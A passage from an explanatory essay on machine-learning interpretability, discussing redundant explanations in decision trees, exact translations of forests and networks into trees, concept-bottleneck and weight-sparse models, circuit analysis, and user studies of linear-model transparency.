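The order of the features makes no difference, and the theorem covers even the smallest possible trees, so better training can't remove the problem. If a bank rejects anyone who shows at least one of 20 warning signs, a clerk can remember the rule in one sentence. But a tree for that rule must have a path that lists 19 signs the applicant did not show before the one she did.

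The tree for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" has no unnecessary conditions, because the output always depends on both values. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has no unnecessary conditions only if its paths form a set of rules in which no two rules overlap and no condition can be removed from any rule. They argue that trees trained on real data are extremely unlikely to meet this requirement.

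Their measurements support this. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with ITI and with Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce interpretable trees. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of 6, partly because deeper trees would usually have had more redundant paths, meaning paths with at least one unnecessary feature. On average, 32.1 per cent of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9 per cent in the ITI trees. The results varied a lot between datasets. In the Interpretable AI tree for the car dataset, 86 per cent of paths were redundant, while in the one for pendigits, none of the 61 paths were.

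Long paths could be shortened the most. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of length 40 to reasons with five or six features. Some of that reduction may come from repetition, since ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path.

Redundant paths also occur in optimal sparse trees, for which an algorithm has proved that no other tree achieves a better combination of few errors and few leaves. Izza and colleagues examined four that other researchers had published and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths in each were redundant. One such tree has 15 nodes and a path that tests five features although two are sufficient. The percentages look worse than those for ordinary trees, but four trees are too few for a comparison, and each has so few paths that one path changes the figure considerably. The optimal tree for COMPAS data, for example,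 has five paths, of which three are redundant. The examples do show that making a tree as small as possible doesn't ensure that its paths are as short as the reasons for its predictions.

Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one had at least one redundant path. In a tree from a medical application, 13 of the 20 paths were redundant. They warn that an unnecessary condition could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

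As a remedy, their algorithm goes through the features on a path one at a time. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether some path in the tree then leads to a different prediction. If one does, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm drops it. For the rejected applicant, it first ignores her late payments and finds that no path with an income below 3 leads to acceptance, so it drops late payments from the explanation. Then it also ignores her income, finds that she could now be accepted, and keeps income in the explanation.

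The time needed to remove all the redundancy grows in proportion to the number of features times the size of the tree. For the Interpretable AI trees, it took between 0.026 and 0.4 seconds per tree, compared with an average of 70 seconds for training. The procedure shortens the explanations without changing the tree.

The algorithm finds a minimal reason, but not necessarily the shortest one. Trying the features in another order might produce a shorter reason, and finding the shortest is NP-hard. A single path can also have many minimal reasons. In one ITI tree, a path of length 10 has 39, each containing two to four features, and somebody has to decide which one the applicant or patient sees.

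More importantly, needing the procedure weakens one of the main attractions of trees, which is that a reader can follow one path and ignore the rest. One path is enough to work out the prediction, but to find out which conditions on it mattered, the reader has to compare it with every path that leads to a different prediction. This is easy with three leaves, but with thousands it takes a program.

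Rule lists have the same weakness. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, extends the argument to lists and sets of rules. One of his examples is a list with six rules and a default, which begins as follows:

1. If x₁ and x₃ are true, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if x₂, x₄ and x₆ are true, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if x₃ is true and x₁ is false, predict 1.

When x₃ is true and both x₁ and x₂ are false, the third rule applies and predicts 1. Its condition, "x₃ is true and x₁ is false", does not guarantee that prediction, because the second rule would predict 0 if x₂, x₄ and x₆ were all true. A correct reason for the prediction is that x₃ is true and x₂ is false. The value of x₁ then doesn't matter, since the first rule also predicts 1. The third rule's condition therefore includes x₁, which is irrelevant in this case, and leaves out x₂, which is needed.

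Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Marques-Silva also assumes this definition, but it isn't the only reasonable one. By Lipton's standard of simulatability, a tree with five leaves is transparent even if its paths contain unnecessary conditions, because a person can still work through the whole tree. A path is also an accurate record of the steps that led to the prediction, though it is misleading to present it as a list of the things that mattered.

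Whether a condition is unnecessary also depends on which output the reader cares about. In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues describe a small tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis. For a humid, overcast day, the path tests humidity and then outlook, although an overcast sky is enough for the answer "yes". But two leaves answer "yes", and the paper gives a confidence, 83.3 per cent, for only one of them. If the other leaf's confidence differs, humidity on an overcast day affects only the confidence of the answer. A doctor who uses a tree to estimate a risk might well want to keep such a condition.

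### Translating forests and networks into trees

Some black-box models can be rewritten as a tree that gives the same output for every input, so the tree's fidelity is 100 per cent, unlike that of an ordinary surrogate. If the form of a tree were enough to make a model understandable, rewriting these black boxes as trees would be a simple way to make them understandable.

The basic way to turn a random forest into a single decision tree is to attach a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one combination of votes, so it can hold the majority decision. The depths of the trees add up and their numbers of leaves multiply. Ten trees of depth 3, with eight leaves each, produce a tree of depth 30 with 8¹⁰ leaves, which is more than a billion.

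Much of that tree is redundant. Some paths have contradictory conditions, such as an income both below 3 and above 5, and many neighbouring leaves give the same answer. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) shows how to find the smallest tree that reproduces a forest exactly. The problem is NP-hard, but the paper's algorithm can handle a range of real datasets by solving small regions of the input space first and then combining the solutions. The paper describes the resulting tree as a simple classifier with all the characteristics of the original forest.

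How simple the equivalent tree is depends on the forest. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), the depth of the smallest equivalent tree is never more than the sum of the depths of the trees in the forest, and some forests reach this limit. One example is a forest in which each tree tests a different yes-or-no feature and the majority wins. An equivalent tree has to keep testing features until one side has a majority, which in the worst case means testing all of them. Because all the features play the same role, reordering the tests can't reduce the number of leaves, so the leaves can be counted exactly.

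| One-test trees in the forest | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 21 | 42 | 705,432 |

The last forest predicts 1 if at least 11 of the 21 features are 1, a rule that a person could apply with a pencil. Translating it into a white-box family produces a tree that nobody could read. An exact translation can therefore make a model harder to understand as well as easier. A later section discusses which functions suit which family.

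Forests whose trees test the same few features in similar ways can have much smaller translations. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* reports that even then, born-again trees contain many regions that contribute little to classifying actual cases. Pruning these regions shortens the tree, but the pruned tree may classify inputs in those regions differently from the forest. It is then a surrogate rather than an exact translation, and someone needs to measure its fidelity.

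Neural networks allow a similar translation if their units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This function is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and the unit in the previous section used it. Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of z. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. A tree can therefore test whether each unit is on, one unit at a time, and put a linear formula in each leaf.

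Consider a network with two such units:

h₁ = max(0, income − 2(late payments))

h₂ = max(0, late payments − 1)

score = h₁ − 3h₂

The equivalent tree has two tests on each path and four leaves.

| Is income greater than 2(late payments)? | Are there more than 1 late payments? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | income − 2(late payments) |
| Yes | Yes | income − 5(late payments) + 3 |
| No | No | 0 |
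| No | Yes | 3 − 3(late payments) |

This translation is useful because the table shows directly that income makes no difference to applicants with many late payments relative to their income. This is harder to see from the network's formulas.

But every additional unit can double the number of leaves. With 20 units in one layer and at least 20 inputs, all 2²⁰ combinations of on and off can occur, so the tree can have 1,048,576 leaves, as many as the full tree of depth 20. If there are exactly 20 inputs, the network has 441 parameters, while the formulas in the leaves of the tree contain about 22 million numbers. For deeper networks, the limit depends on the total number of units in all layers. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, but many of these may be impossible, so the actual tree can be much smaller.

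The tree's tests also combine features, whereas an ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time. A test such as "is income greater than twice the number of late payments?" involves two features, and in a larger network each test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs. When the features vary continuously, an ordinary tree can only approximate this kind of sloping boundary with a staircase of small steps.

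As a result, the translation doesn't make even single predictions easier to follow. For each input, the network with 20 inputs and 20 units needs 400 multiplications in the first layer and 20 more for the output. Following one path through the equivalent tree also takes 420 multiplications, because it involves 20 tests with 20 weights each and then a formula with 20 weights. The reader still can't say what any of the weighted sums mean.

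A narrower kind of translation avoids some of the growth. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to derive a tree from a set of decisions that a network has already computed. The inputs and output of each decision form one path, so a tree built from 200 decisions needs at most 200 paths. But the tree is equivalent to the network only for those decisions, and it isn't guaranteed to show how the network would treat a new case.

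*Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that any decision tree of height h can also be translated into a three-layer network that computes exactly the same function, with 2ʰ − 1 units in the first layer, one for each test in a full tree. For a tree of height 20, that is 1,048,575 units. The paper also proves the converse for three-layer networks whose weights and activations meet certain constraints, so these networks and decision trees can represent exactly the same functions. If model family alone determined whether a function was understandable, the same function would be understandable as a tree but not as a network, whatever its size.

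The choice of notation still matters. Once a model is a tree with one feature per test, the procedure from Izza and colleagues can remove unnecessary conditions from its explanations, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. But if the tree is exponentially larger than the model it came from, an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree can still be far too slow relative to the size of the original model. The procedure also doesn't handle the trees that come from ReLU networks, because their tests are weighted sums. Writing out the tree is a good way to understand a network with two units, but the tree for a network with hundreds of units may be too large to print or read.

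## How can a black-box family contain models that people can understand?

Black-box families have no minimum size, so they include some very simple models. A neural network with no hidden layers feeds its inputs straight into the output and computes a weighted sum, so it is a linear model. If its output unit applies the logistic function, the network is a logistic regression. Adding hidden layers with only linear units keeps the model linear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, and a reader can multiply the weights out. A random forest with one tree is a decision tree.

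Networks with non-linear hidden units can be understandable too, so the understandable networks are not all just white-box models under another name. Researchers have also made parts of much larger networks understandable, either by restricting the networks during training or by studying them afterwards.

### A network with two hidden units

Imagine a form with a "yes" box and a "no" box, which is valid only if exactly one of them has a tick. Let x₁ be 1 if the "yes" box has a tick and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be the same for the "no" box. This network checks the form:

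h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the ticks. The second counts the ticks beyond the first, so it is 1 only if both boxes are ticked. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, so a form with two ticks gives 0. A person can work through the whole network in seconds and say what every part means, so it is simulatable and decomposable in Lipton's terms.

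No additive model, including any linear model, can separate the valid forms from the invalid ones. In an additive model, the scores of the two valid forms add up to f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₁(0) + f₂(1) + 2b, and so do the scores of the two invalid forms. The valid forms therefore can't both score above a cut-off while the invalid ones both score below it.

The same two units also work for a form with 20 boxes. If k boxes are ticked and k is at least 1, the output is k − 2(k − 1) = 2 − k, which is positive only when k is 1. With no ticks, the output is 0. So a positive output means that the form is valid. The network now has 40 weights in its first layer, but they are all 1, and the same explanation applies. A decision tree for this rule has to keep testing boxes until it finds a second tick or runs out of boxes, so it needs at least 211 leaves.

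Training would probably not produce such tidy numbers. If we multiply everything inside h₁ by 3.7 and divide its weight in the output by 3.7, the network computes the same function but looks less like a counter. A network can also reach the same answers by a different mechanism. With h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and an output of h₁ + h₂, the first unit detects "yes without no" and the second "no without yes", and neither counts anything. Someone who knows only a network's outputs can't tell which mechanism it uses. Some questions are hard to answer even for small models, and a later section covers theorems on how hard small ensembles and shallow networks can be to explain.

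### Neural additive models

A neural network can have many thousands of weights and still be understandable if it processes each feature separately. A neural additive model, published by Agarwal and colleagues in 2021, gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. As in any additive model, one plot per feature shows the whole model, so people can understand it without reading the weights.

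An ordinary network with several hidden layers becomes a neural additive model if we set to zero every weight that would mix two features before the final sum. The resulting model cannot represent interactions between features, so we cannot use it to check the two-box form. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) adds that neural additive models, like linear models and trees, rely on inputs that already mean something to a person. Images and text do not meet this condition.

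### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model contains a layer in which each unit stands for a concept that people have labelled in the training data. Suppose a hospital trains one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. A deep network first turns the pixels into scores between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". A second part, usually linear, calculates the grade from these scores alone. Training reduces the errors in both the concept scores and the grade. If a radiologist disagrees with the score for bone spurs, she can correct it and see how the grade changes.

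Only the second part is a white box. The step from pixels to concepts is as hard to follow as in any other image model, so the whole model resembles the earlier example of a decision tree whose only feature is a neural network's risk score. But the radiologist can check for bone spurs by looking at the X-ray, which nobody can do for a risk score.

This check works only if the score for bone spurs reflects bone spurs and nothing else. Suppose one hospital treats more severe cases, and the network can recognise images from its scanner. The network could learn to score clear bone spurs 0.93 at that hospital and 0.91 everywhere else. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the second part could put a large weight on the difference and so use the hospital to predict the grade. Researchers call this concept leakage. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical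 report from a company that builds such models, explains that if the second part learns from the network's own scores, reducing the error in the final prediction pushes the network to put information into the scores beyond what their labels describe.

One remedy is to train the second part on the human labels. If the labels are all 0 or 1, the second part can't learn to use a difference of 0.02. But then it isn't trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use. Guide Labs compromises by always substituting the labels for the scores at the start of training and doing so less often later, which leaves some room for leakage.

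Another remedy is to give the extra information its own channel, called a residual, so that the concept units don't need to carry it. The question then is how much the prediction depends on the residual.

A third response is to test whether the scores mean what their names suggest. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking the order of the scores. If a person judges one object redder than another, the model should also give it a higher score for "red". They tested three ready-made models that process both images and text on copies of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them could change their answer when the same two images swapped places. This matters because developers use such models to label concepts automatically when human labels are too expensive. For one of the three, the researchers recovered the correct order without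 retraining by matching each image to the most similar one in a sorted set of examples, which shows that the model contained the necessary information about redness but did not use it properly in its answers.

### Language models with concepts

A fixed list of concepts rarely contains everything a model needs for its predictions, especially for language. Barbiero and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation by training five small language models on simple stories. One was an ordinary model, and the other four passed their predictions through 623 labelled concepts. The four differed mainly in how they treated information outside the concepts.

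| Model | Information outside the concepts | Parameters | Perplexity compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | No separate concepts | 4.21 million | – |
| Pure bottleneck | Discarded | 4.92 million | More than ten times as high |
| Free residual | Used without restriction | 9.78 million | Higher by a small factor |
| Steerling-like | Kept apart from the concepts by the training objective | 6.07 million | Higher by a small factor |
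| Isolated residual | Used, but unable to affect the training of the concept part | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept models |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The last model is the researchers' own design. Its concept part trains only on its own errors. The residual learns to correct the concept part's predictions, but training the residual doesn't affect the concept part. Switching the residual off therefore leaves the same concept model that training without a residual would have produced. They also trained the residual so that changing a concept would shift the whole model's output as much as it shifts the concept part's. With a free residual, changing a concept had about a third of the effect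 it had in the pure bottleneck, and the isolated residual roughly doubled that effect.

Barbiero and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". When they switched the residual off, perplexity rose to about the level of the pure bottleneck, so most of the accuracy comes from the residual, which has no named concepts. Suppose an image model labels an object "apple" if its total score is above 0. The concept part gives a score of +2 because the object is round and small, but the residual adds −3. The model's answer is "not an apple", and the concepts don't explain why. The design does guarantee that someone can extract the concept part intact. If the training for consistent effects succeeds, the design also ensures that correcting "round" changes the final score by the expected amount.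 Both properties are useful, but they don't make the whole model understandable to a person.

Their own mathematics supports this. They show that predictions from concepts can't contain more information about the right answer than the concepts do, and that the concepts can't contain more than the original input. If the concepts leave out something relevant, a model restricted to them loses accuracy, however well it is designed. A longer list of concepts would reduce the loss but give the reader more to take in. In the abstract, they also claim that the interpretable models match the ordinary one, but in the experiments section they report that residuals close "most of" the gap. The models have 4 to 10 million parameters, which is far too few to establish what happens at the scale of commercial systems.

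Guide Labs has built a much larger one. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters as the first that can trace any token it generates to its input context, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, the company describes a module that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. The technical report gives a more complicated picture. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state h (a list of numbers that represents the text so far) into three parts:

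h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part comes from about 33,000 labelled concepts. The unknown part comes from about 101,000 directions that the model learned without anyone naming them in advance. The residual is what remains after subtracting both parts from h. Because the model's last step is linear, each part's contribution to every token's score can be calculated exactly.

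The three parts add up exactly to h because the residual is defined by subtraction. They would do so even if the concepts explained nothing, so what matters is how much the known concepts contribute. Training randomly removes the residual, which encourages the model to rely on it less. But the company's measure of "concept contribution" counts unknown concepts as well as known ones, so a high value doesn't show that predictions depend on concepts a person can name. The concept module makes up only 4 per cent of the parameters, and nearly all the rest belong to an ordinary deep network that determines how strongly each concept applies.

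Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In a series of smaller models, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. These results are encouraging, but the company was testing its own product, and all the models could also rely on unknown concepts and a residual.

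In the one outside check of how Steerling uses its concepts, Barbiero and colleagues tested whether small changes in the model's internal state before the output could be expressed as changes in its known concepts. About 500 concepts, or 1.5 per cent of the known ones, were enough to account for almost all of these changes. In a comparable test of the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, they found that its next token was largely independent of that reasoning. Steerling's concepts therefore seem to substantially affect its output. This partly answers a concern, raised in a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match concept labels might make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. But the test covers only small changes, and it doesn't show that each concept means what its label suggests. Five hundred concepts are also too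 many for a reader to keep in mind, and the model's predictions got worse when the researchers kept only the 16 most active ones.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to constrain a network is to limit its connections and let training determine the concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For each token, a transformer keeps a row of numbers called residual channels, which are unrelated to the residual in a concept model. Its layers read from and write to these channels. Attention layers copy information from one token's position to another, and the other layers work on each position separately.

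The researchers trained models with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the units to be active at once. A unit with just a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many channels, so training favors representing each concept in one place.

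Even then, the model as a whole is too big to read. The researchers therefore looked for circuits, the parts of the model that it needs for particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they isolated the circuit as follows:

- They attached a switch to every node, meaning a unit or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel.
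- Turning off a switch froze the node at its average value over the training data, so that it no longer responded to the input.
- An algorithm then searched for a setting of the switches that left as few nodes on as possible while keeping the error on the task below a fixed limit.

The remaining nodes and their connections are the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well overall. Freezing everything outside the circuit preserved performance on the task, but freezing only the circuit made performance much worse.

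The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to simulate by hand. Near the start of the network, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

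Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Because the average falls as the text gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes with very long lists. They were right, and such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had looked for is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

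However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly clear. Each circuit also explains only one task, and its units may take part in others. For example, the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them.

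Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. It is less certain that the circuits show what the full model does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. This could happen because, as the two networks for the yes/no form show, a mechanism can give all the right answers without being the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues themselves call freezing nodes at their averages an imperfect test.

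A sparse model may also do the same thing in several places. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 units each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gave to the expected word, but removing the circuit cut this probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, the model could still predict the word without the circuit, which suggests that other parts of the model did the same job. What researchers find also depends on how they look for circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies this problem in models with about 416 million parameters, of which up to 90 per cent are zero, leaving at least about 42 million non-zero weights.

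The main drawback of the method is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more of them to zero improves interpretability but makes predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable language models. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so people might need automated tools to make sense of them, and would then be relying on a program's report again.

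### Ordinary networks understood after training

Researchers can sometimes understand a network that nobody designed to be readable. The classic example comes from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a small transformer with one layer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 after 112. They found that the network had learned to use angles. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, for a few different whole numbers k, and stores the sine and cosine. It then combines two numbers, a and b, using formulas from school trigonometry:

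cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Here A and B are the angles for a and b. Angles start again after a full turn, just as the sums start again at 113, so the network needs no extra step to handle the wrap-around. For each possible answer c, with angle C, it computes a score from cos(A + B − C), which is highest when c is correct. Removing the frequencies that the explanation relies on ruined the network's performance, but removing the others did not.

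So ordinary training can produce a network with a short, exact explanation, even though that explanation isn't visible in the individual weights. But the task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and mathematicians already understood it fully, so the researchers could recognise the formulas when they found them. It is much less clear what to look for in a model that writes essays.

In large language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of a few features from a very large collection. People can often name these features. Gao and colleagues report that one group built circuits from such features, but needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. They also report that researchers at Anthropic used a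 related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to trace circuits in commercial models for many kinds of behaviour. The Anthropic researchers had to trace each prompt separately, and their method does not fully explain why an attention layer draws information from one word and not another.

The extra network may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that many of a language model's own units provide as sparse a description as a sparse autoencoder's features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly from those units. This makes circuits easier to find in ordinary models, but even when a circuit has few units, somebody still has to work out what each one means.

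Tools that replace part of a model with something simpler can, like any surrogate, match the model's outputs while concealing how it reached them. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers tested one such tool on a small logical model whose workings they already knew. The tool turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps that gave the same outputs. For example, if a model first works out "a and b" and then combines the result with c, the explanation might connect all three directly to the answer.

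Ordinary networks also contain many connections that have no useful function. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on this kind of research, features have to share channels when a model has more features than channels. Two features that never occur together can then appear strongly connected, which misleads anyone trying to understand the model from its weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a researcher on the OpenAI project says that avoiding this interference is the big advantage of weight-sparse training.

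Gao and colleagues have tried to bring this advantage to existing models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal values of the two. They changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to predict a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they call the results preliminary. For now, researchers can explain particular behaviours of ordinary large models but not a whole model.

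### Is a constrained network a new family?

A defender of the usual labels could argue that neural networks are black boxes, and that constrained models such as neural additive models and weight-sparse transformers belong to a new, white-box family that happens to use the same components.

It is hard to argue that sparse weights put a network in a different family. Setting a weight to zero changes a parameter but leaves the formula the same, so a network with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights has the same form as one with none. Allowing only a quarter of the units to be active does change the formula slightly, but the network also has sparse weights, and those are what make the circuits small. The case for a shared family is stronger for concept models, because the labels that give the concept units their meaning come from people and don't appear in the formula.

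We can define narrower families, such as "networks with at most 50 non-zero weights" or the "decision trees of depth 3" in the previous sections. But anyone who separates readable networks from the rest should also separate small trees from trees with 10,000 nodes. The labels would then describe size and constraints, and we could no longer tell from the names "neural network" and "decision tree" which models people can follow. The objection also doesn't apply to the modular-addition network, since nobody restricted its form to make it readable.

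The objection is still a useful warning that training an ordinary network on a realistic problem is unlikely to produce an understandable one. Most of the understandable networks in this section exist because somebody built them by hand, restricted their training or gave them a very simple task.

### Can a black-box model answer "what if?"

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, prove that standard black-box models are never causally interpretable. Causal interpretability is different from whether people can understand a particular model, so the theorem does not contradict the examples above.

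One example is a model that predicts from a photograph whether people would call a face attractive. Somebody asks what the model would have predicted if the person had smiled. A model is causally interpretable for this question if the photograph and the model are enough to determine the answer. Researchers have proved that this is the case exactly when changing the feature in question would not affect any other feature the model uses. A model that works on the raw photograph always fails, because a smile would change the photograph and the model contains no information about how.

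Small, readable models can fail as well. Consider this invented one, in which each feature is 0 or 1:

score = 2(smiling) + 3(high cheekbones), predict "attractive" at 4 or more

A person who isn't smiling and whose cheekbones don't look high gets a score of 0. Smiling can make cheekbones look higher. If smiling would make this person's cheekbones look high, it would raise the score to 5 and change the prediction. Otherwise, it would raise the score to 2 and the prediction would stay the same. Anyone can follow the model's arithmetic, but we can't use it to work out which would happen. We can work out the effect of smiling with a model that uses only smiling and gender, because smiling doesn't change a person's gender.

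The theorem's condition concerns a model's features, not its form. A deep network whose only inputs are smiling and gender would meet it, while a decision tree with a single test on one pixel would not. "Black box" here means a model that takes the raw input, whatever its family. The result is still important for anyone who wants to use a model to answer questions about changes in the world. In the researchers' experiments, models that could be used to answer more of these questions predicted less accurately, because they couldn't use features like cheekbones.

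The narrower question from the weighbridge example, about what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same, still has a definite answer for every model in this section. In the invented model, setting "smiling" to 1 without changing the cheekbones input gives a score of 2.

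## What do experiments with people show about family and size?

A model's structure suggests how hard it should be to follow, but only experiments with readers can show how well people actually manage. Researchers have given people linear models, trees, rules and small neural networks and measured what they could do with them. Depending on the study, "interpretable" refers to one of four outcomes:

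- Predicting the output. The reader works out or estimates the model's prediction for a case, as in Lipton's simulatability.
- Spotting an error. The reader notices that a prediction is badly wrong and departs from it.
- Feeling that one understands. The reader rates the model as clear or convincing.
- Deciding better. The reader's own final judgement becomes more accurate.

Studies that measure different outcomes can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

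### Linear models with two or eight features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the size of a linear model and kept almost everything else the same. In four experiments, 3,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated apartment prices with a model's help. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other added six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

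Both versions had the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for nearly all the apartments. Any difference in behavior between two groups was therefore due to how the researchers presented the model rather than how good its predictions were.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 1,000 of whom had a model to help them. They practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They only had to learn that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers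 hadn't planned this comparison, but a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Most surveys would call a linear model with eight familiar features a white box, and anyone with a calculator could compute its predictions exactly. Most participants probably estimated them instead, and the extra numbers seem to have made that harder.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with a model gave more accurate estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. A third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured how far people moved towards the model after making a first estimate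 of their own:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Here too, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Neither version of the model uses the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 and the prediction is much too high. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the weights did less to correct this prediction than those who did not.

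Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and people may have stuck too closely to a number they had just written down. Those who saw the weights had correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, while the others had often guessed lower because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the groups did equally well. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out this step, and people who saw the weights again did worse, so the written estimates can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination of rooms, the difference essentially disappeared.

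The weights can still help someone who is looking for faults. The researchers designed the misleading apartment after seeing from the weights how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. But the participants had a different task, pricing one apartment after another, and they were members of the public rather than people who check models for a living.

### Longer rules and more concepts

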